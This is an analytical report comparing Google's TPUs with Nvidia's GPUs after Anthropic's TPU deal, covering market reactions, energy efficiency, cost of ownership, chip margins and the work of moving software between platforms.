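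| April 7, 2026 | S&P 500 | Broadcom | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 a.m. | −1.0% | +2.8% | +0.2% |
| Close | +0.1% | +6.2% | +2.1% |

Broadcom beat the S&P 500 by about 3.8 percentage points in the morning and 6.1 by the close. The deal was the obvious reason for a gain this large, but it may not explain all of it. More than half of the rise in the share price came after 11 a.m., when the news was many hours old. Late in the day, Pakistan's prime minister asked Trump to extend the deadline, and the whole market recovered. Chip shares did better than most, according to Reuters' *Wall Street closes mixed, with signs of progress* (2026), and Intel rose 4.2% on news of its own.

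IO+ reported "a small drop" in Nvidia's shares before the market opened and took it as a sign that investors now saw real competition. The drop is weak evidence of that, because the main indexes also opened about 1% lower that morning. Neither Reuters nor Briefing.com mentioned Nvidia in its market report that day. On April 8, the United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire and the S&P 500 rose 2.3%, according to Briefing.com. That rise would have hidden any delayed reaction to the deal.

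Nvidia's shares had reacted much more visibly in November 2025, when the technology news site The Information reported that Meta, one of Nvidia's biggest customers, was in talks to spend billions of dollars on TPUs for its own data centers from 2027. Nvidia fell more than 7% at one point on November 25, wiping out nearly $350 billion of its market value, according to Wallstreetcn's *A piece of news ignites the market, the AI competitive landscape changes* (2025). It recovered most of the loss and closed down 2.6%, at $178, according to *Nvidia Stock Slumps 2.6% on Report That Meta Will Use Google’s AI* (Raghunath, 2025).

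In an unusual public reply, Nvidia wrote on X that it was "delighted by Google's success" but still "a generation ahead of the industry", and that its GPUs were more versatile than custom chips. Nvidia had a commercial interest in making these claims. Roytburg (2025), in *Nvidia is so spooked by Google’s sudden AI comeback*, contrasted them with the view of Brian Kersmanc, a fund manager at GQG Partners who was pessimistic about Nvidia. Kersmanc pointed out that Google had trained its well-reviewed Gemini 3 model on TPUs. The model was new at the time, so investors were reacting to it as well as to the report about Meta.

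A report about talks therefore seems to have moved Nvidia more than a signed deal did. One likely reason is that the deal surprised investors less. Anthropic was already a large TPU customer. Broadcom's chief executive had told investors in March that Anthropic's demand would exceed three gigawatts in 2027, according to Startmag. The main new information on April 6 was Google's long commitment to Broadcom, which would explain why Broadcom's shares rose so much and why Naji singled it out. Meta's possible move to TPUs was more of a surprise, and it suggested that Google could win over companies that had relied on Nvidia.

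Even a clear one-day fall in Nvidia's shares is weak evidence of how serious a threat is. The shares should fall by 2.5% if investors come to believe there is a 10% chance that TPUs will reduce the value of Nvidia's future profits by a quarter, but also if they become certain of a 2.5% loss. If no other news caused it, a price change shows how investors' average expectation moved, but not whether they see a small chance of a large loss or a certain small one. It also doesn't show whether they were right about the chips.

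### What the two sides disagreed about

Sometimes openly and sometimes by implication, the two sides differed over five factual claims:

- TPUs do more useful computing than Nvidia's GPUs for each watt of power they draw.
- For the same amount of work, TPUs cost less to own and run than Nvidia's GPUs.
- A large AI developer can move its software from Nvidia's platform to TPUs at an acceptable cost in time and engineering.
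- TPU sales take business away from Nvidia even while the whole industry is short of chips.
- Other large buyers of computing power will follow Anthropic in adopting TPUs.

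## Do TPUs do more computing per watt than Nvidia's GPUs?

TPUs probably do more work per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs on some tasks, but there is little public evidence that they lead overall. The TPU's design is a good reason to expect an advantage, though Google does not publish each chip's power draw, and most published efficiency figures compare a company's new chip with its own older one.

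### How a systolic array saves energy

Suppose a model has to multiply a list of 256 input numbers by a 256-by-256 grid of weights. This takes 65,536 multiplications, and the chip has to add each product to a running total. For each multiplication, a very simple processor would fetch an input, a weight and the total from storage, then store the new total. That adds up to more than 260,000 trips to storage, each of which uses energy.

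The TPU's systolic array avoids nearly all of them by passing numbers from unit to unit. According to *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), the Ironwood chip first loads one weight into each of the array's 65,536 arithmetic units, where it stays. The inputs then enter at one edge and the finished totals leave at the far edge, so no intermediate total goes to memory.

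Once the array is full, it does 65,536 multiplications at each tick of the chip's clock, while 256 inputs enter and 256 results leave. It uses the same weights for many inputs in a row.

A bigger array saves more energy, because doubling its sides from 128 units to 256 quadruples the multiplications but only doubles the numbers that cross the edges. Google made this change in Trillium, the generation before Ironwood. Patel and colleagues report that Trillium has twice the peak speed of the earlier TPU v5p while drawing much less power, although the two chips are similar in size and use the same manufacturing process. Some of the power saving probably comes from Trillium's smaller memory, which is only a third the size of the v5p's according to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*.

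A TPU also has less circuitry that sits idle. A GPU needs hardware to schedule thousands of small tasks and switch between them. Google leaves more of this planning to a compiler, which translates the program into instructions before it runs. At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, Google's engineers said they designed separate chips for training and inference partly because idle circuitry takes up space on the chip and part of its power budget, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026*.

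### What flexibility buys

When a model's grids are too small to fill the array, the compiler pads them with zeros, and the units that receive the zeros do no useful work. In Meta's Llama 3 8B model, the grids used for attention (the step that relates each piece of text to earlier ones) are 128 numbers wide in one direction, so Ironwood can use at most half of its array for that step. In OpenAI's gpt-oss, that width is 64, so the limit is a quarter. Ibarra and colleagues explain that GPUs waste very little capacity on either model because they multiply in smaller blocks.

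Jensen Huang made a broader case for flexibility in April 2026. In the interview *Jensen Huang*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that AI repeats the same predictable matrix multiplications, which is what a TPU does best. Huang replied that better manufacturing improves chips by only about 25% a year. He argued that gains of ten times or more have to come from new algorithms, and that researchers need a programmable chip to invent them. One of his examples was the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many subnetworks for each piece of text.

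Huang's argument is partly about energy, because a flexible chip running a better algorithm can use less energy than a specialized chip running an older one. But TPUs can run mixture-of-experts models too. Google's engineers got one working efficiently on Ironwood in 2026, though it took them hundreds of hours. Specialized chips may therefore delay the benefits of a new algorithm more often than they prevent them.

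Nvidia has meanwhile adopted some of the TPU's specialization. Its data-center GPUs have had matrix-multiplying units, called tensor cores, since 2017. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that Rubin's tensor cores are twice as fast as Blackwell's on 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Rubin can also store each weight as a 3-bit pointer to a short table of values. This takes about a quarter less memory than a common 4-bit format, so the chip would use less energy moving weights. The saving depends on whether a model stays accurate with weights compressed this way.

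### What the specifications show

The table gives figures per chip. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and a "linked system" is a group of chips joined by fast direct connections so they can work as one computer.

| Accelerator | Peak petaflops | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power | Linked system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | 4.6 (8-bit) | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | about 1 kW (estimate) | 9,216 chips |
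| TPU 8t | 12.6 (4-bit) | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | not published | 9,600 chips |
| TPU 8i | 10.1 (4-bit) | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | not published | 1,152 chips |
| Blackwell (GB300) | 5 (8-bit), 15 (4-bit) | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.4 kW | 72 GPUs |
| Vera Rubin | 50 (4-bit, sparse) | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | about 2 kW (estimate) | 72 GPUs |

The two power estimates are rough. XPU.pub derived Ironwood's from Google's statement that 9,216 chips need nearly 10 megawatts. Rubin's is based on figures that Ibarra and colleagues published in July. At one speed setting, Rubin produced 5.4 times as much text per megawatt as a GB300 and about 5 times as much per dollar, while costing about 1.5 times as much per hour. Together, these ratios imply that Rubin needs about 1.4 times the GB300's power.

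Peak speeds are easy to misread because they depend on the number format. Ironwood reaches 4.6 petaflops with 8-bit numbers but only 2.3 with 16-bit numbers, because shorter numbers need less circuitry. StorageReview reports that the TPU 8t's largest system has nearly three times the computing power of Ironwood's, but this compares 4-bit operations with 8-bit ones. Sources also disagree about which format a figure uses. heise online gives 11.6 exaflops of 8-bit computing for the TPU 8i's 1,152-chip system, which works out to 10.1 petaflops per chip, but Tom's Hardware lists that same per-chip figure as 4-bit.

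Jon Peddie Research cites Nvidia's figure of 50 petaflops for Rubin. This is a "sparse" figure, meaning the chip reaches that speed by skipping part of the calculation, so comparing it with Google's figures requires an adjustment.

The power figures are also hard to compare. The GB300's 1.4 kilowatts is its thermal design power, the most that the chip alone should draw for long. As SemiAnalysis' *Thermal design power* explains, memory, networking, ordinary processors, power conversion and cooling all use more power on top of this. Ironwood's one-kilowatt figure is calculated from the power of a whole system, so it may already include some of that.

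With those reservations, Ironwood's peak in 8-bit work is about 4.3 to 4.6 petaflops per kilowatt, against about 3.6 for the GB300. Ironwood's lead is therefore 20% to 30%, and possibly more if its figure includes networking. The GB300 leads in 4-bit work, where it reaches nearly 11 petaflops per kilowatt. Ironwood has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, and its 8-bit peak is less than half that rate. Some models lose quality at 4 bits, so developers can't always use the GB300's extra speed.

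Memory bandwidth per watt often matters more than computing per watt when a model is generating text. Ironwood moves about 7 terabytes a second per kilowatt, the GB300 just under 6 and Rubin about 11. The TPU 8i would match Rubin only if it drew less than about 0.8 kilowatts, which is less than Ironwood draws. Google partly compensates by giving the 8i 384 megabytes of very fast on-chip memory, three times as much as Ironwood has, to hold data that the chip would otherwise read from its main memory.

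### A worked example with one gigawatt

Suppose a site can draw one gigawatt, or a million kilowatts, and its owner can choose between two hypothetical chips. Chip A has a peak of 4 petaflops per kilowatt and chip B a peak of 3, counting all the site's power use, including cooling. The owner's model needs 200 billion operations for each token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and customers pay 10 cents per million tokens. The site runs all year and sells every token it produces.

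Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in real work. At 30% utilization, a site full of chip A does 1.2 million petaflops of useful work. At 200 billion operations per token, the site produces 6 billion tokens a second, which bring in $600 a second.

| Chip | Utilization | Tokens per second | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 6.0 billion | $18.9 billion |
| B | 30% | 4.5 billion | $14.2 billion |
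| A | 20% | 4.0 billion | $12.6 billion |

At equal utilization, chip A's better efficiency is worth $4.7 billion a year. The owner can't close that gap by buying more of chip B, because the site has no power left to run more chips. But if chip A reaches only 20% utilization, it earns less than chip B. Chip A breaks even at 22.5% utilization when chip B runs at 30%, because 22.5% of 4 equals 30% of 3. Software strongly influences which case applies.

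Patel and colleagues think TPUs achieve higher utilization than Nvidia's GPUs. They estimate that Google or Anthropic, with their excellent engineers, could reach 40% in training, compared with a rule of thumb of 30% for Nvidia's GPUs. One reason is that Nvidia calculates peak speed from the highest clock speed a chip can reach, which the chip can't sustain within its power limit. Even in tests designed to show the hardware at its best, Blackwell reached only 70% to 80% of its stated peak.

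The building also affects computing per watt. Power usage effectiveness is a site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers. SemiAnalysis' *Power usage effectiveness* contrasts a ratio of 1.5 with about 1.1 at modern AI sites. At a one-gigawatt site, a ratio of 1.5 leaves 667 megawatts for computing and a ratio of 1.1 leaves 909, so the same type of chip would do 36% more computing per watt of site power.

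### What the makers claim

In the same interview, Huang said of Nvidia, "We are the highest tokens per watt architecture in the world." He gave no figure for TPUs. His evidence was that Google had not entered them in two public benchmarks, MLPerf and SemiAnalysis's InferenceMAX (now called InferenceX). Their absence is weak evidence against the chips, especially since Google until recently made them mainly for its own use.

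Google and Nvidia each compare their new chips with their own older ones, so these figures don't compare TPUs with GPUs. Google claims a twofold efficiency gain for its eighth-generation TPUs over Ironwood and, according to Data Center Dynamics, says Ironwood is nearly 30 times as efficient as the first TPU it rented out. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, an August 2026 post on Nvidia's blog, Koparkar (2026) announced that Rubin's throughput per megawatt was up to 30 times that of the Blackwell-based GB300 when running AI agents.

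The 30-fold figure also depends heavily on the speed at which Nvidia measured it. When a chip generates text for many users at the same time, it reads the model's weights from memory once and uses them for everyone. Serving more users together yields more tokens per unit of energy, but each user's text arrives more slowly. An efficiency figure therefore needs a speed target, usually in tokens per second for each user. Nvidia chose 160 tokens per second and ran DeepSeek V4-Pro on recorded agent tasks. It published the result before SemiAnalysis had reviewed it.

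An older chip can compare very badly with a newer one when it runs near its maximum speed. In July, the cloud company CoreWeave reported that Rubin produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200, an earlier Blackwell system, on the DeepSeek R1 model. Ibarra and colleagues point out that CoreWeave used GB200 results from 2025, before a year of software improvements. They compared CoreWeave's Rubin data, which they had not verified, with their own July 2026 tests of the GB300. Rubin led by a factor of about 2 at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, about 4 at 200, and 5.4 at 300, where the GB300 could barely run the model.

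### What the tests found

MLPerf can't settle the dispute because its recent rounds offer little to compare. Google's last TPU entry in the inference tests before the April 2026 deal was Trillium, in April 2025, according to Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. Nvidia had the fastest time in every MLPerf training test published in June 2026, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. But a short training time isn't evidence of low energy use, because a company can cut the time by adding chips, and Nvidia used 8,192 GPUs for one of these tests.

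MLPerf results show how quickly efficiency can change on the same hardware. Nvidia reports that its partner Nebius got 2.7 times as many tokens from a GB300 system as the first entries had six months earlier, with no increase in the system's power. Software alone made far more difference than the 20% to 30% gap between Ironwood and the GB300 in their specifications.

The first outside test of Ironwood against Blackwell came in September 2026. Ibarra and colleagues at SemiAnalysis ran Qwen3.5 397B, an open mixture-of-experts model, in 8-bit form on Ironwood and on Nvidia's B200 and B300, which are Blackwell GPUs in smaller servers. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At 20 tokens per second for each user, Ironwood processed 9,364 tokens per second per chip, counting input and output, against 8,903 for the B200 and 8,925 for the B300. Answers took longer to begin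 on Ironwood, at 5.4 seconds on average against 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300.

Ironwood's 5% lead disappears at higher speeds. SemiAnalysis's published costs at 100 tokens per second imply that Ironwood produced about 14% fewer tokens per chip than the B200 and 18% fewer than the B300. Ironwood's advantage per dollar, the test's headline result, comes more from its lower price than from its speed.

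These results are per chip, and converting them to results per watt requires a guess about power use. Ironwood does more computing per watt than the B200 at the slower speed if it uses less than 1.05 times the B200's power, and at the faster speed if it uses less than 0.86 times. Nvidia rates the B200 at about one kilowatt for the chip alone. If Ironwood's estimated kilowatt is also for the chip alone, the two are about equally efficient at the slower speed and the B200 is ahead at the faster one. If that estimate includes networking and cooling, Ironwood is probably ahead at both.

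Nvidia's larger systems did better. The same article compares Ironwood with a 72-GPU GB300 rack that used disaggregated serving, in which some chips process the requests and others generate the answers. At medium response times, the rack produced about 30% more tokens per dollar, even at the low cost Google pays for TPUs. A GB300 costs more than twice as much per hour, so each GPU must have produced roughly three times as many tokens as an Ironwood chip. To match the GB300's tokens per watt, Ironwood would have had to use less than a third of its power, which is very unlikely.

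SemiAnalysis calls that comparison "apples to bananas" because the software available to outside TPU customers did not yet fully support disaggregated serving. Google has used this technique on its own TPUs for years, so it probably gets better performance from Ironwood than this test showed. Anthropic may too, because its engineers have experience with TPUs. But Google's engineers had tuned the software specifically for Qwen3.5, and a model whose grids fit the array badly could do much worse.

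The test also used single requests with random text, whereas AI agents reuse most of the earlier text at each step. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) report in *The Iron(wood) Throne* that many TPU customers were asking for results on agent workloads because they expect to spend a growing share of their inference budgets on them.

The evidence so far supports a modest TPU advantage over Blackwell in 8-bit work when serving many users at moderate speeds, but not a general advantage. Nvidia's best Blackwell systems were probably ahead for customers who depended on Google's public software in September.

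Anthropic's 3.5 gigawatts will consist of newer TPUs, which will compete with Rubin. If the TPU 8t and 8i both double Ironwood's efficiency, as Google says, they will match Rubin's twofold gain over Blackwell at ordinary speeds but fall behind at high speeds, where Rubin's gain is larger. The 8i could do better because Google designed it for fast responses, with a network in which a message between two chips makes at most 7 hops instead of 16. SemiAnalysis forecasts that the 8i will be competitive with Rubin. Unless tests show that the new TPUs are much more efficient than Rubin, a buyer short of electricity has little reason to leave Nvidia for efficiency alone.

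## Are TPUs cheaper than Nvidia's GPUs?

The case for TPUs rests more on cost than on efficiency. Google almost certainly pays less for computing on its own Ironwood chips than it would on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Outside customers save less, and Nvidia's best systems can be cheaper for some work. Public estimates barely cover the newer TPUs that Anthropic will receive from 2027.

### What a unit of computing costs

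Total cost of ownership is everything it costs to own and run a system. To compare two chips, a buyer has to divide that cost by the work each one does:

Cost per unit of work = (equipment + networking + building + power + financing, per year) ÷ (useful work per year)

Useful work is the chip's peak speed, times its utilization, times the hours it runs.

Anthropic pays an estimated $25,000 per Ironwood TPU when it buys finished racks. Repaying that over five years at 6% interest takes about $5,900 a year, which covers the equipment, the networking inside the rack and the financing. Peterson (2026), in *Anthropic*, puts the cost of a building with a power connection at $2 million per megawatt per year, or $2,000 for a TPU that draws one kilowatt. Electricity at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $700. This rough estimate totals about $8,600 a year, or 99 cents an hour, and excludes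 staff, spare parts and the network between racks.

Ironwood's peak is 4.6 petaflops in 8-bit work. In the example, each petaflop of useful computing costs 54 cents an hour at 40% utilization and $1.07 at 20%. Breakdowns raise the cost too, because a broken chip still costs money. According to Patel and colleagues, Google accepts lower peak speeds in exchange for hardware that fails less often.

A chip's price is a poor guide to the cost of using it. Ibarra and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that a Vera Rubin GPU costs its owner $3.57 an hour, nearly twice the $1.84 of a GB200. But text from the GB200 still cost about 1.5 times as much at ordinary speeds, because Rubin produced far more text per hour. Software can matter even more than the chip. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) shows three software techniques raising one B300 GPU's output from about 1,000 to about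 14,000 tokens per second.

Some comparisons also mix different kinds of price. Geopolitechs' *Are TPUs beating GPUs?* warns against comparing what a TPU costs to make with what a GPU costs to buy. List prices can mislead too. In November 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis used Google's list price of $2.70 an hour and found that its Trillium TPU did five times worse per dollar than Nvidia's GPUs. Patel and colleagues objected that no large customer pays anything close to that price, and that the TPU software in the test was only a few months old.

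### SemiAnalysis's cost model

The most detailed public estimates come from SemiAnalysis, which sells the full cost model behind them. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated what Ironwood costs Google and what it costs an outside customer who rents it from Google's cloud:

| Ironwood compared with Nvidia | Google | Outside customer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour against GB200 | 44% lower | up to 30% lower |
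| Cost per hour against GB300 | about 53% lower (implied) | up to 41% lower |
| Cost of useful training work against GB300 | 62% lower | 52% lower |
| TPU utilization needed to break even | 15% | 19% |

The last two rows assume that the GB300 reaches 30% utilization. The third row also assumes 40% for the TPU.

For the outside customer, the model uses Anthropic's estimated price of $1.60 per TPU-hour. That is 41% below the GB300's price, so the GB300 costs about $2.71 per hour. Dividing each price by the chip's peak 8-bit speed gives an hourly cost per petaflop of 35 cents for Ironwood and 54 cents for the GB300. Dividing again by utilization gives the cost per petaflop actually used, which is 87 cents for Ironwood and $1.81 for the GB300. This is the 52% saving.

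If both chips reached 30%, the saving would be 36%. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the price, but the rest depends on Anthropic's engineers using TPUs more efficiently than most companies use GPUs. That is plausible, though no public training test confirms it.

Smaller customers probably pay more than Anthropic. Patel and colleagues put Anthropic's price at the low end of what they had heard, and expected Google to offer good terms to a customer that orders so many TPUs and helps shape future ones. But the model seems to compare the price of renting a TPU, which includes Google's profit, with the cost of owning a GB300. A company that rents its GPUs also pays a cloud provider's profit. Nishball and colleagues' figures imply that renting a GB300 for five years would cost about $3.50 an hour, more than twice Anthropic's estimated price for Ironwood.

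In September 2026, Ibarra and colleagues replaced the assumed utilization with measured output, though only for inference. From their test of Ironwood against the B200 and B300, they calculated the cost per million tokens:

| Test condition | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens per second for each user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

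Ironwood was 19% cheaper than the B200 in the first case and 8% cheaper in the second. The saving was largest at a slow 20 tokens per second per user, where Ironwood produced 50% more tokens per dollar, so each token cost a third less. At a median response time of around 30 seconds, the B200 was slightly cheaper.

These results use the cost to a company that buys TPUs. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* puts Google's own cost at $1.03 an hour. At that cost, Ironwood's advantage over the B200 rises from 50% to 77%, which implies that an outside buyer pays about $1.21 an hour. Google could cut its prices by roughly the difference before it lost money. SemiAnalysis had lowered its estimates for both Ironwood and the GB200, so Google's hourly cost was still 44% below the GB200's, as in the 2025 model.

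Jensen Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that no company could show him a platform with better performance for its total cost than Nvidia's. The September test partly contradicted him. Ironwood delivered more performance per dollar than Nvidia's smaller Blackwell servers, but Nvidia's 72-GPU rack still beat Ironwood per dollar at medium response times, and Nvidia kept its lead in 4-bit work.

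### The eighth-generation TPUs against Vera Rubin

Rubin removes much of Ironwood's price advantage. Nishball and colleagues calculate that a cloud company must charge at least $4.92 an hour for a Rubin GPU to earn its usual return on a five-year contract. That is 28 cents an hour per petaflop of peak 8-bit speed, compared with about 70 cents for a rented GB300 and 35 cents for Ironwood at Anthropic's 2025 price. At the utilization rates in the 2025 model, each petaflop actually used would cost 87 cents an hour on Ironwood and 94 cents on Rubin.

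Anthropic's new capacity will use later TPUs, whose costs are much less clear. SemiAnalysis has not published a cost for the TPU 8i outside its paid products. In TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* (2026), the Gartner analyst Chirag Dekate said Google and Nvidia were working in "two different trade-off spaces", so a single figure may not settle whose chips are cheaper.

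The 8i would match Rubin's cost per petaflop at $1.03 an hour, which is what the older Ironwood costs Google. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) gives Rubin's peak as 35 petaflops for 4-bit work when it doesn't skip any of the calculation. Rubin costs its owner $3.57 an hour, or about 10 cents per petaflop, and the 8i's peak is 10.1 petaflops. If memory bandwidth matters more than peak compute, the 8i could cost up to $1.40 an hour and still match Rubin. Both limits would be higher if the 8i achieved higher utilization than Rubin. The $1.03 limit would also double if the 10.1 petaflops are for 8-bit work, and published specifications disagree on whether they are.

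Contracts signed in 2026 suggest that Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's Ironwood TPU cost similar amounts per megawatt. According to Peterson, recent Vera Rubin deals with the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda cost about $16 million per megawatt per year. Forkast reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $10 billion over six years for 133 megawatts of Vera Rubin computing in Norway, or about $12.5 million per megawatt per year. At $1.60 per chip-hour, Ironwood costs about $14 million per megawatt per year if each chip draws a kilowatt. But Rubin probably does more work per watt than Ironwood.

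Anthropic's lease with Broadcom looks cheaper. It costs $125.2 billion over five years, which is $5.0 million per megawatt per year if it covers 5 gigawatts, or $7.2 million if it covers 3.5. Adding a building and electricity at the rates used above brings the annual total per megawatt to $7.7 million or $9.9 million, respectively.

Anthropic has to arrange separately to house and run these machines, so owning Rubin is a fairer comparison than renting it. Chu and colleagues report that a Rubin chip can draw up to 2.3 kilowatts. If each GPU draws 2.7 kilowatts including its share of the rack, the owner's cost of $3.57 per GPU-hour comes to about $11.6 million per megawatt per year.

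On these rough figures, the leased TPUs are 15% to 34% cheaper per megawatt. Rubin would have to do about 17% to 51% more work per watt to cancel out the saving. It probably won't at ordinary speeds, provided the new TPUs are as efficient as Google says, but it might for customers who want very fast responses. The lease also commits Anthropic to paying rent on racks it may not need, and the price doesn't account for that risk.

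### Where the margins go

Nvidia charges about four times what its products cost to make, a gross margin of about 75%. The most common explanation for why TPUs are cheaper is that they avoid this markup, but outside customers who rent TPUs still pay Broadcom's and Google's margins. Broadcom earns a high margin on the chip, the most expensive part of the system. Google's margin seems modest in the 2025 model, where Ironwood cost Google about $1.28 an hour and Anthropic paid $1.60, leaving Google about 20% of the price.

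In the April interview, Patel suggested to Huang that a custom chip only had to be "not more than 70% worse" than a GPU, since buyers were paying Nvidia a 70% margin. Huang put Nvidia's margin at about 70% and the margin on custom chips at 65%, and asked, "What are you really saving?" He didn't say where the 65% came from.

This example uses illustrative inputs to show how much a 10-point difference in margin is worth. Nvidia and the custom chip's seller each spend 100 to make the parts, and their margins are 75% and 65% respectively. The parts make up 60% of the Nvidia buyer's total cost, and all other costs are the same for both buyers.

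| | Nvidia | Custom chip |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of making the parts | 100 | 100 |
| Price of the parts | 400 | 286 |
| Buildings, power and other costs | 267 | 267 |
| Total cost of ownership | 667 | 552 |

The TPU's parts are 29% cheaper than the GPU's, but its total cost is only 17% lower, so the saving disappears if the GPU does 21% more work. With Huang's own figure of 70% for Nvidia, the total saving is about 9%, and the GPU needs to do only about 9% more work to cancel it.

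Huang's arithmetic is sound, but his argument treats Nvidia's and Broadcom's margins as if they applied to the same things. Nvidia earns its margin on nearly everything in the rack, whereas Broadcom earns its high margin mainly on the chip. Suppose half of the 100 goes on the accelerator, sold at a 65% margin, and half on other parts, sold at a 20% margin. The system then sells for 205. If Google keeps 20% of the final price, the customer pays 257, which is 36% less than Nvidia's 400. The total saving rises to about 21%. Geopolitechs says TPUs also generally cost less to make than GPUs. If so, the saving would be larger.

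Nvidia could respond by lowering its price. In the first example, it would match the custom chip by charging 286 instead of 400, and would still have a 65% margin. A cheaper TPU may therefore reduce Nvidia's profit before Nvidia loses customers.

### Paying less without switching

The option of switching to TPUs can lower the price a company pays for Nvidia's GPUs, even if it never uses a TPU. Suppose a company could do a job with $80 million of TPUs and $10 million of work to adapt its software. Nvidia could then charge it at most $90 million for GPUs that do the same job, even if the company would have paid $120 million without an alternative. This limit holds only if the company could really get the TPUs and run its software on them.

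The best-known evidence is Patel and colleagues' estimate that OpenAI saved 30% on Nvidia chips. They count Nvidia's investment in OpenAI as a discount, but Nvidia received shares in return. The investment would be a discount only if Nvidia paid more than the shares were worth, and OpenAI's value later rose. The estimate is better evidence that Nvidia helped OpenAI finance its purchases than that Nvidia cut its prices.

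Competition probably did influence that decision. Huang told Patel that Google and Amazon had won Anthropic's business by investing in it early, when Nvidia could not. He called this his mistake and said he would not repeat it. By then, Nvidia had reportedly committed up to $30 billion to OpenAI and $10 billion to Anthropic.

Nvidia has also held back on price. Nishball and colleagues estimate that equipment costs rose only from $37.4 per watt for the GB300 to $38.1 for Rubin, although Rubin does more than twice as much work per watt. They think Nvidia could have charged about 40% more for its Rubin servers, and they suggest two possible reasons it didn't. Higher prices would push customers toward other chips, and regulators might see them as an abuse of Nvidia's dominance. Huang says Nvidia never raises prices when demand rises, because it wants customers to be able to depend on it. Any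 of these reasons could explain the prices, so Nvidia's restraint is only weak evidence of pressure from TPUs.

Nvidia's price differences are clearer for networking equipment. According to Nishball and colleagues, Nvidia can charge a small cloud company twice what a hyperscaler pays for the same switch. Hyperscalers have engineers who can build cheaper networks from other suppliers' parts, and small companies usually don't. But the difference adds only about 10% to the cost of a whole cluster, and Nvidia charges all its customers similar prices for GPUs. If particular buyers had used the threat of TPUs to get large discounts, GPU prices should vary more. Any benefit from that threat has probably come through investments, or through lower prices for everyone.

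Shortages also weaken the threat to Nvidia. The rental price of Nvidia's older H100 on one-year contracts rose 40% between October 2025 and the spring of 2026, while Google was selling more TPUs than ever. Cloud companies, not Nvidia, set those prices, but the increase shows that the alternatives were too scarce to hold them down.

### What Anthropic's accounts reveal

Anthropic's published totals don't show what each kind of chip costs it, because they combine different kinds of chip and include more than the cost of answering customers' requests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives one figure for the first half of 2026. The expense for the third quarter alone was $9.863 billion, according to Sacra.

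The amended prospectus shows how expensive computing becomes when a company needs it quickly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter on revenue of $17.0 billion. The $5 billion it spent on short-term computing was about half of the quarter's computing expense. Anthropic blamed this higher-cost capacity for most of the fall in its margin, and the ratio of its revenue to its computing expense fell from 2.08 to 1.72.

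Even a breakdown by chip could mislead, because the contracts differ so much. A TPU on a five-year lease should cost less per hour than a GPU rented at short notice, even if the GPU is better value. For example, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for a Memphis data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. That would be nearly $7.80 per GPU-hour, almost five times Ironwood's estimated price, but the contract reportedly covers a second cluster too, so the real price would be lower.

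Anthropic's profit margins don't show which chip is cheaper either. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues linked a 67% cut in the price of Claude Opus to the low cost of computing on TPUs. In May 2026, Nishball and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models had risen from 38% to more than 70% that year. They attributed the gains on Opus to better software for Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs, and to replacing Hopper GPUs with Blackwell ones.

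## How hard is it to move AI software from Nvidia to TPUs?

A cheaper chip saves money only if the customer's software runs well on it. By late 2026, developers could sometimes get an ordinary model running on a TPU by changing a single line of code, but making it run fast still took specialist engineers. Anthropic has such engineers, but most companies don't.

### The layers between a model and a chip

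Developers write a model in a framework, a library of ready-made parts for AI programs. The most popular is PyTorch, which Facebook (now Meta) began developing in 2016. By one estimate, 85% of AI applications use it (Сизов, *Google приєднався до Amazon у атаці на Nvidia*, 2026). Google has its own framework, JAX. In either, a programmer can tell the computer to multiply two grids of numbers without specifying how the chip should do it.

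The compiler, which for TPUs is Google's XLA, then translates the program for a particular chip. Compilers don't always find the fastest method, so engineers write kernels for the steps that take the most time. A kernel is a small program that controls exactly how the chip moves and processes data.

A large model needs many chips, and communication libraries combine the chips' partial results. Companies that run open models usually add a serving engine such as vLLM or SGLang, which groups users' requests to keep the chips busy.

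| Layer | On Nvidia's GPUs | On TPUs | Work needed to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | JAX or PyTorch | Little for PyTorch users |
| Compiler | Inductor and Triton | XLA | Mostly automatic, but new errors to fix |
| Kernels | CUDA or Triton | Pallas | Rewriting and retuning |
| Communication | Nvidia's NCCL | Google's libraries | A new plan for dividing the model among chips |
| Shape of the model | Flexible | Best in multiples of 256 | Retraining, if the shape fits badly |

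CUDA ties customers to Nvidia mainly through kernels and communication libraries. Developers also use "CUDA" loosely to mean all the software others have built on Nvidia's platform over nearly 20 years.

### What has to change in attention

The attention step relates each new token to the earlier ones using a set of numbers for each earlier token. The serving engine keeps these numbers in the KV cache so that the chip doesn't have to recalculate them. The cache grows as the text gets longer, and with hundreds of users it can take up much of a chip's memory.

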